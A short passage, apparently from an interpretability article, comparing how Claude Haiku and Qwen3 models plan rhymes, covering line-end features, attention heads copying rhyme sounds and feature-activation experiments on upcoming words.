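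Haiku's rhyme planning has no counterpart in the small models. A previous-token head also leaves information for later use, but only about text that is already there, whereas the "rabbit" features stand for a word the model has yet to write and affect the words before it. Qwen3's usual way of rhyming is closer to the simple circuits. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end make heads attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyming sound. In the 14-billion-parameter model, some couplets also involve features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model writes "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, but few outputs were coherent while also containing the word and leading up to it.
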